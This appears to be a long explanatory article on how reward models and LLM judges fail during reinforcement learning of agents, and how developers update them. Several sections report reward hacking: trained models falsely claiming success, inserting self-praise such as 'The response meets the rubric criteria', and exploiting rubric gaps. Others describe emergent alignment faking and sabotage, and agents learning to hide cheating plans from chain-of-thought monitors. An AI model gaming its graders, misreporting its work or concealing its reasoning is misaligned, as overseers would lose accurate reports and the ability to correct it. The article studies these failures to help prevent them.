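| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction itself may not have produced these gains. Random errors only shrink the signal, so uncorrected training still updates the model in the right direction on average. The forward correction also replaces GRPO's within-group comparison with fixed weights, which may account for part of the improvement.

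Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and every attempt. They still worked in one test where this was false. Cai and colleagues made the checker reject 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, with a false-positive rate of 20% in every format. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6, even though J was positive for every format, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9. However, Zhu and Kang found that the corrections didn't help on the wrong answer keys. There, the checker is right on most questions and always wrong on the rest, so no single error rate describes the dataset, and the corrections cannot identify which questions have wrong keys.

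### Accurate graders that teach slowly

The error rates describe graders that accept or reject attempts. For graders that give scores, the usual measure of accuracy is the share of pairs of attempts they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the grader must also give clearly different scores to the attempts that the agent is likely to make, which this measure does not capture. They call the spread of these scores the reward variance.

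Suppose two judges rank an agent's four memos in the same, correct order. One scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the other 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second barely separates the memos. It may use the rest of its scale for differences that no longer appear in this agent's work, such as between an empty memo and a finished one. For a weaker agent that often sends empty memos, the same judge would have a high reward variance and could be a good teacher. A benchmark that ranks reward models without taking the agent into account can't measure this.

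Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows learning however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. For example, a grader that scores one excellent memo far above the rest but reverses the order of all the others is wrong about most pairs, yet it still pushes the agent towards an excellent memo. In experiments with single written answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than the true reward.

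When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the variance is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. For software agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes finer rewards to distinguish between attempts with the same test result. A judge that does so adds useful variance, provided the differences it finds are real.

That condition matters especially with GRPO, which removes the scale of the rewards. In principle, this makes up for the small spread of the second judge's scores. But Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory extend to GRPO. GRPO also enlarges random variation in a judge's scores along with the real differences. If the judge's scores vary by 0.05 from one reading to the next and the real difference is 0.01, the order of the four memos will be mostly chance.

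## What happens when the agent learns to exploit the reward model?

Random errors in a judge's scores slow learning, but no behavior earns them reliably, so the agent can't learn to produce them. Errors that depend on what the agent does are more dangerous. Suppose the agent makes three kinds of attempt at the invoice job:

| Kind of attempt | Share at the start of training | Chance that the judge accepts it |
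|---|---|---|
| Finishes the job | 40% | 90% |
| Fails, and the memo says what is missing | 58% | 5% |
| Fails, but the memo claims that everything is reconciled | 2% | 95% |

At the start, the judge grades 91% of attempts correctly. Its false-positive rate is 8% and its false-negative rate is 10%, so J is 0.82, which is high. But falsely claiming to have finished the job earns an average reward of 0.95, while finishing it earns only 0.90, so training favors the false claim. If the agent ends up making that claim every time, the judge will grade only 5% of attempts correctly.

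A false claim of success can earn more reward than an honest attempt, even when the judge usually catches it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its honest attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. The agent's average reward is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 per attempt. It would do better by always claiming success falsely, even if the judge accepted only 14% of those claims. Honest attempts earn less on harder tasks, so a lower rate of judge errors is enough to make cheating the better strategy. This is a reason to expect more cheating on long agent tasks than on single answers.

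Reward hacking is when a model raises its measured reward in ways that don't serve the task's purpose. The model can learn to do this without planning it. If it occasionally makes a false claim by chance and that claim earns a higher reward, training makes such claims more likely. Over-optimization means training past the point where further increases in measured reward make real quality worse.

### The rise and fall of true reward

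Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of single written answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

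The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy had moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence between their probabilities. With d as the square root of that divergence, and a and b as fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gain in gold reward was

best of n: d(a − b·d)

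reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a reflects the early benefit of optimization, and b reflects how quickly exploitation reduces that benefit. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The second curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

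Larger reward models and more labels led to higher gold rewards. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's did.

Random noise can't easily explain the fall in the true score. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the reward model's score is noise, but the true score still doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise caused the fall. Errors that depend on the answer's content could explain it.

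More labels help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labeled comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons of single answers, a curve of this form fit the results closely. The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover fresh labels on the model's latest attempts.

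### A planted error

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested selective errors by deliberately adding one to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on single answers with an ordinary judge, but added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen quirk. The quirks were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tested each quirk separately on two datasets, for a total of eight runs.

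The model learned to exploit the planted quirk in six of the eight runs. In those runs, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two, the quirk was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reward it often. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted quirk and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

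Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the quirk had appeared mostly in good answers early in training, presumably because reinforcing those answers also reinforced the quirk. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the first errors a model exploits may be hard to spot because they initially look like signs of good work.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

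A judge using a rubric can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write single answers to medical and science questions, without tools.

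For each subject, they trained one model with rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with rewards from a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' grades but never supplied rewards. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

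Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. They calculated what share of this new credit was incorrect, meaning that all three panel members rejected it:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

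By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the medical model's new credit was undeserved, even though the judge had initially agreed with the panel on five out of every six criteria. The undeserved share rose similarly in medicine for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept its gains.

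The judges made three kinds of mistake, in fairly equal numbers:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. In the invoice job, the judge might credit "reports both missing credit notes" when the memo reports one.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. A memo that lists $4,200 and $3,900 side by side might get credit for explaining the difference.
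- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but too general. A paragraph about the risk of double billing might count as identifying the invoice that a supplier billed twice.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A stronger judge therefore seems to reduce all three kinds without eliminating any.

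In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), some answers earned credit simply for including a claim that they were correct. The paper trained models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B grading the answers against rubrics. Before reinforcement learning, some models imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. Others wrote their own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

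After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of answers from the first kind of model, and 1.7% from the second, for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, a model of the first kind described the derivation without giving it and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to an answer with actual formulas.

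Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to credit claims of correctness alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the first kind of model and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the second. So the judge could detect the missing content but hadn't been instructed to look for it. Closing one loophole may open another. In a separate run, the researchers trained the larger model without the prompt's instruction to maximize the score, and it learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

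A stricter remedy is to make the judge quote the text that meets each criterion, and check that the quotation appears in the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for their final evaluation but not for the training reward, so its effect on exploitation during training is unknown. It should work well against empty claims of success. It wouldn't help against an invented early-payment discount, which a judge can quote as easily as a true explanation. To catch that, the judge would also have to quote the supplier's email.

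### When the rubric omits something

Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is what one would expect from a rubric that mostly rewarded what an answer included and penalized errors and padding only slightly.

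The comparison without the rubric wasn't entirely neutral, because the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. The panel also consists of language models, not doctors, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than the exact percentages.

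*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultation, again with single answers. It trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics combined by a weighted sum. The model's score on each question's own detailed rubric, called coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness was scored on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

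The paper blames the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase can change it.

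They also proposed a remedy called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the invoice rubric, explaining the $300 difference and reporting the two credit notes could form one group. A memo that reports the credit notes but invents the explanation would earn nothing for either. The total reward is still the sum of the group scores, so the agent would keep most of the reward for a perfect memo even if it also demanded a refund.

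| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing only how the criteria are combined recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum is part of the problem. A single overall rating is simpler than ProRubric and does as well, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one rating beat the weighted sum. But no version is nearly as appropriate as the untrained model. The rest of the loss may come from what the rubrics omit, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue, since even ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

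The effect also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model attack a rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A rubric might, for instance, check that an answer names Paris as the capital of France but not that it puts Paris on the right continent. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses credit, and the attack is repeated for up to seven rounds.

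Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Revising the rubrics using ordinary answers gave only 72.8%, so the attack mattered. They also report the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning. The method can only fix defects that the attacker finds and the judge detects. A model in training produces far more answers than seven rounds of attack do, so it may still find other defects. Evolving rubrics, such as DR Tulu's, can add criteria when that happens.

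### Slowing exploitation or stopping in time

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes shortcuts harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each rubric, typically 30% to 50% of the criteria, and choosing a new part at every step. All attempts in a GRPO group are graded on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

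They trained Qwen3 models on single medical and science answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tracked their real quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per word. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising. Dropout reduced the decline:

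| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score, stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows exploitation but doesn't stop it. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its best point would have given a score 10 points higher than the dropout run's average late in training. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

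Similar criteria weaken the method too. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria as a block. But giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most made the medical model worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

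The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop training early, because it usually keeps rising until the end. A stronger judge can grade a small sample of answers instead, but repeated checks are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a less expensive signal in the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking around the halfway point. In all four main runs, the stopping step indicated by this signal was within 100 steps of the panel's choice.

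But that signal measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. Early stopping also helps only if quality rises before it falls. In the consultation experiments, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a developer who cared mainly about appropriateness would have had to stop almost immediately.

A KL penalty has much the same limits. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given KL distance, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the model from learning.

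### Exploitation by multi-step agents

All the experiments so far in this section used single answers. Measurements from agents are scarcer, but Wan and colleagues made some in their computer-use experiments. When an agent trained on rewards from CUAJudge, about five sixths of the improvement in the judge's scores was not real when measured by the checking programs. With SeekJudge, less than a third was not real. These experiments were small, but they show how much the choice of judge can matter.

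Agents have more ways to exploit a judge than models that only write answers. Both can write a false claim, but an agent can also alter a spreadsheet or pad its record with searches. Padding may be the hardest to catch, because the judge has to decide whether the searches served any purpose.

### Cheating that spreads

Exploitation may also affect how a model behaves outside the tasks it learned to cheat on. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's own coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, which included faking agreement with its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious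 users and trying to sabotage code.

Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting did not stop the cheating, but it largely eliminated the wider misbehavior. This suggests the harm came partly from what cheating implied about the model's role.

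Most of the cheating in this study exploited code-checking programs rather than learned reward models, and the researchers had told the model about the cheats beforehand. It's unclear, then, how often an agent that learned to exploit a lenient reward model for office memos would develop similar problems. Still, the study gives developers a reason to care about reward hacking even when the task is unimportant.

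One way to detect cheating is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. An agent might write that it can't find the credit note and will say none exists. If a grader saw this and lowered the reward, training would discourage the false claim, but it would also favor attempts that make the same claim without writing down the plan. The developers could then lose their best evidence of cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it doesn't show graders the chain of thought.

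Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader removes some evidence, but the loss may be small, since Sun and colleagues' computer-use judges were almost as accurate without it. Agent-RRM, by contrast, bases its score partly on the agent's reasoning, which may help it find faults but also rewards the agent for writing whatever reasoning scores well. Hiding the reasoning doesn't make the grader harder to fool, so its main benefit is that people or separate monitoring systems can still use the chain of thought to look for cheating.

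## How is the reward model kept accurate as the agent changes?

Early stopping and rubric dropout limit how far an agent can exploit a fixed grader, but they don't make the grader more accurate. To train for longer, a developer has to update the grader, because even one that starts out accurate becomes less accurate as the agent changes.

A reward model can become less accurate during training partly because the agent's attempts change. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran versions of an agent from early, middle and late training on the same test tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each failure. In online shopping and search tasks, the main causes of failure had largely changed by the end. In household and science simulations, some early mistakes persisted alongside new ones. A reward model that learned only from early attempts will have seen few of the later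 mistakes, and training steers the agent toward whatever the reward model overrates.

The speed of this decline depends on the grader and the task. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model for 100 steps against a judge designed to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout. But 100 steps is a short run, since Mahmoud and colleagues' model with the weak judge began to decline only after step 200.

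### The update cycle

The usual remedy is a repeating cycle:

1. Train the agent against the current grader.
2. At intervals, have a trusted judge, such as a human expert, grade a sample of the agent's latest attempts.
3. Stop when the trusted scores fall while the grader's scores keep rising.
4. Collect trusted labels on the latest attempts and use them to update the grader.
5. Resume training, from either the current agent or an earlier version.

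The labels need to come from recent attempts, as Christiano and colleagues found with their Pong player.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this cycle on small models that gave single written answers. A larger reward model replaced human judges. Over-optimization shrank over the rounds but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round.

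Reward models trained on the labels from every round did much better than those trained only on the latest labels, probably because a reward model trained without the old labels can stop penalizing an old fault, and the agent can then return to it. Restarting each round from the original policy was also reliable, whereas agents that continued from an over-optimized policy often failed to recover. However, restarting discards the previous round's training, and the growing pool of labels makes each new reward model slower to train.

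Some systems shorten the cycle to a single training step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses part of its data to update the grader at every step, before the grader scores the rest. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, and reports better results than training on labels collected in advance.

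### Learning from an expert's written feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert labels the cycle needs. In place of a human expert they used a language model much stronger than the one in training. They tried two tasks:

- Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.
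- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

The expert wrote a critique of each sample it graded and gave a score out of 100. But most samples got their reward from a weaker grader based on the same model as the policy.

To find the highest achievable gain, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples. The average expert score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of this gain they could recover with methods that used fewer expert scores. Training with a weak grader and a fixed prompt recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These figures are somewhat generous because Ye and Benton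 used expert checks to find the best point to stop training.

In one version of the cycle, only the grader's prompt changes:

1. The policy writes new samples, and the expert grades some of them.
2. The expert compares its own critiques of ten samples with the weak grader's, then writes a rubric to bring the weak grader closer to its judgment. It produces 20 candidate rubrics for stories or 10 for plans.
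3. The weak grader tries each rubric on 800 stories or 960 plans that the expert has also graded. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert together provide the reward.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 samples. If its average score hasn't fallen significantly, training continues with the same rubrics. Otherwise, the cycle starts again.

In the other version, the weak grader is fine-tuned to reproduce the expert's complete critiques and scores. It needs a large first batch of labels, because fine-tuning the story grader on a small batch made it agree with the expert less than prompting alone did. It then gets a new batch every few hundred steps.

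| Weak grader | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, fewer labels | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more labels | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first round. With research plans, it did no better than the fixed prompt. Fine-tuning was much more effective, and the time savings could be large. Grading 100,000 invoice attempts by hand would take 25,000 hours. A twentieth of that is 1,250 hours, or about seven and a half months of work for one person, though writing critiques would add to it.

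The critiques were worth the extra work in this experiment. Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, with as many labels as the most heavily fine-tuned grader. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert on the latest stories, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps every time. A score of 55 doesn't show whether a story is full of clichés or has a plot that makes no sense, so the grader may learn to penalize an unrelated feature that is common in low-scoring stories. A critique names the fault, and graders that learned from critiques without scores did as well as those that learned from both. However, the grader trained on scores alone also differed in that it gave a number without first reasoning in writing, which may have made it easier to exploit.

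Over-optimization was hard to reverse, so the rubric version checks for it every 50 steps. To separate the quality of the grader from the damage already done to the policy, Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B from the beginning with graders from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, but training recovered the full gain only with graders from the second and third rounds. The first-round grader had seen only the untrained model's stories. Later graders had also seen more labels, which may explain some of the difference.

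Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and neither task involved tools. A critic can judge a story just by reading it, but an accountant has to search the inbox before she can usefully critique an invoice memo. Human experts may also disagree with one another more than an expert model disagrees with itself.

### Updating graders and critics for agents

The experiments with agents involve tool use over many steps, but they have a different limitation. Each task has a known answer, an official score or a checking program, so the model that gives feedback is never the only way to grade the agent's work.

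Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained a step grader together with the agent, for both computer use and the household game ALFWorld. The grader judges each step three times, giving +1 or −1 each time, and

step reward = outcome + average of the three judgments

The outcome is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. In training, the grader's reward for each judgment is the step reward multiplied by the judgment, which is +1 for an approval and −1 for an objection. Suppose two of the three judgments approve a step. If the attempt succeeds, the step reward is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so the grader receives +1.33 for each approval and −1.33 for the objection. If the attempt fails, the step reward is −1 + 1/3 = −0.67, so the grader receives −0.67 for each approval and +0.67 for the objection.

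Even if all three of the grader's judgments go against the outcome, they can only bring the step reward to zero, not reverse its sign. This ties the grader to real results but also encourages it to reject sound steps in failed attempts. Updating the grader instead of keeping it fixed raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 51.1% to 55.6%. In computer use, the rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.6%, a gain of about three tasks out of 230.

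Other systems update a critic, which writes advice for the agent but doesn't supply its reward. In ECHO, the system from Li and colleagues, the agent makes an attempt, the critic writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. The environment scores every attempt from 0 to 1. The agent's reward is its new score, s₂, while the critic's reward depends on the improvement over the first score, s₁:

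critic's reward = log((1.1 − s₁) / (1.1 − s₂))

The critic's reward is 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. Training therefore strongly rewards the critic for finding the small faults that remain when the agent is already good.

With ECHO, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 across the four environments, compared with 70.6 for ordinary GRPO. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, the average was only 69.5, so an outdated critic was slightly worse than none. (The paper gives the loss from freezing as 9.25 points, but its four scores imply 8.3.)

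*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both search agent and critic. The agent can ask for feedback in the middle of a search, and each attempt is graded against a known answer. After every 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers pair successful and failed attempts that were similar up to the request for feedback, then train the model to prefer the feedback that came before the success. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 52.5%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary GRPO from the same starting point.

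Another test paired agents with critics from different rounds. From the third round on, every agent did best with the critic from its own round. The final critic wasn't the best for earlier agents, so it had adapted to the current agent's mistakes rather than simply improving overall.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) updates a rubric and the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. The model's weights stay unchanged, so the method isn't reinforcement learning. New criteria are drawn from recent failures and guide changes to the harness. Like DR Tulu's system, the method drops criteria that are no longer useful, but it can also restore one if the fault it checks for returns. It keeps a change to the harness only if the agent's score improves enough on separate validation tasks. The average score on held-out test tasks rose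 from 44.2 to 53.7.

The table compares a fixed grader, critic or rubric with an updated one:

| Experiment | What changes | Outside standard | Fixed | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ALFWorld | Agent and step grader | Success in the game | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Agent and critic | Environments' scores | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2Wiki questions | One model in both roles | Known answers | 83.6 | 86.6 |
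| Chen and colleagues, final test | Rubric and harness | Scores on validation tasks | 44.4 | 53.7 |

The rows use different measures, but updating helped in all four experiments. Chen and colleagues' system scored 45.8 without any rubric, slightly more than with a fixed one. These results are good evidence that feedback becomes outdated as an agent trains, but weaker evidence about invoice memos, where the updated grader would have to replace human judgment instead of adding to a reliable score.

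### When the grader and agent drift together

Updating the grader creates a new risk if its labels come from the agent's own model or a similar one. Suppose the grader accepts a memo with an invented early-payment discount, the agent invents more of them, and the grader then learns from these memos as examples of good work. The two models will agree more and more while the memos get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that both models in such a loop can end up relying on the same shortcuts. It recommends tying the loop to preferences from outside it or having the models search for each other's weaknesses.

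*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) proposes a method that needs no outside labels and revises the rubric when its scores no longer separate the attempts in a group. But a rubric that favors invented explanations can separate attempts just as clearly as one that favors true ones, so clear separation isn't evidence that the rubric is right.

A stricter approach is to mix fixed reference data into every update of the reward model and block updates that move too far from it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes this, but only conjectures that the process will settle without collapsing. The reference data also has to remain relevant, because a grader can't learn from memos written at the start of training how to judge mistakes the agent only began making later.

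Even exact checks don't prevent every problem. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained one small set of added weights for both the policy and an additional grading task. The model passed more of its training problems, but its score fell on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One likely cause is that the two jobs competed for the same weights. Sharing weights isn't always harmful, since Liu and colleagues' search agent shared its weights with its critic and improved on all six sets of questions from outside its training data. A developer needs tasks separate from the training data to tell whether sharing has hurt the model.

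### Dividing a limited label budget

Suppose the finance lead's company can pay accountants to grade 3,000 memos, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each. The developer has to decide how many of these labels to use for training the grader and how many for checking it. She can't check the grader fairly on memos it was trained on, but she can check it on new labels first and then add them to the training data, as Ye and Benton did.

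A reliable check needs many labels. If the memos' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score of 100 memos has a standard error of 1.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.1. A fall of 2 points could easily be chance, while a fall of 6 probably isn't. Halving the error takes four times as many memos. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to measure how closely a grader agrees with the expert.

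The best way to divide expert labels between training the grader and checking it depends on how well the grader holds up as the agent trains against it. In Ye and Benton's rubric version, most expert labels went to choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization. The fine-tuned graders were more robust, so the labels could go into training them instead, and they could be updated on a fixed schedule. A developer with an untested grader should probably start with frequent checks and reduce them only if the grader holds up.

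Ye and Benton tried labeling the attempts on which the weak grader's scores varied most or differed most from the expert's, but neither method made the rubrics agree better with the expert than labeling attempts at random did. A random sample is also representative, which is necessary for checking the agent's average quality.

Labels from recent attempts also become lopsided as the agent improves. If it succeeds 90% of the time, 100 new labels contain only about ten failures. In this case, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) gives each success a weight of 0.1 and each failure a weight of 0.9, so that both groups count equally. But weighting can't add kinds of failure that are missing from those ten.

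For questions with definite answers, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) divides the training tasks into three groups. Some tasks get true labels. Others use the model's own answers as labels, with less weight, if a classifier rates those answers as reliable. The system skips the rest. It also uses the true labels to help retrain the classifier after each round. This could save expert time on the invoice job, but the classifier would have to catch explanations that are confident but false.

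### When people can't judge the work

The update cycle assumes that someone can judge the agent's work, given enough time. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Ye and Benton distinguish work that experts can judge, but too slowly for training, from work that is too difficult for any person to judge. Their method addresses only the first kind.

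Suppose the agent attributes the $300 difference to a foreign tax rule that nobody at the company understands. The accountants may approve the explanation because it sounds convincing, and the grader will learn from their labels to approve it too. As the agent becomes more persuasive, the accountants' scores will rise along with the grader's, so the check for over-optimization won't detect a problem, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help.

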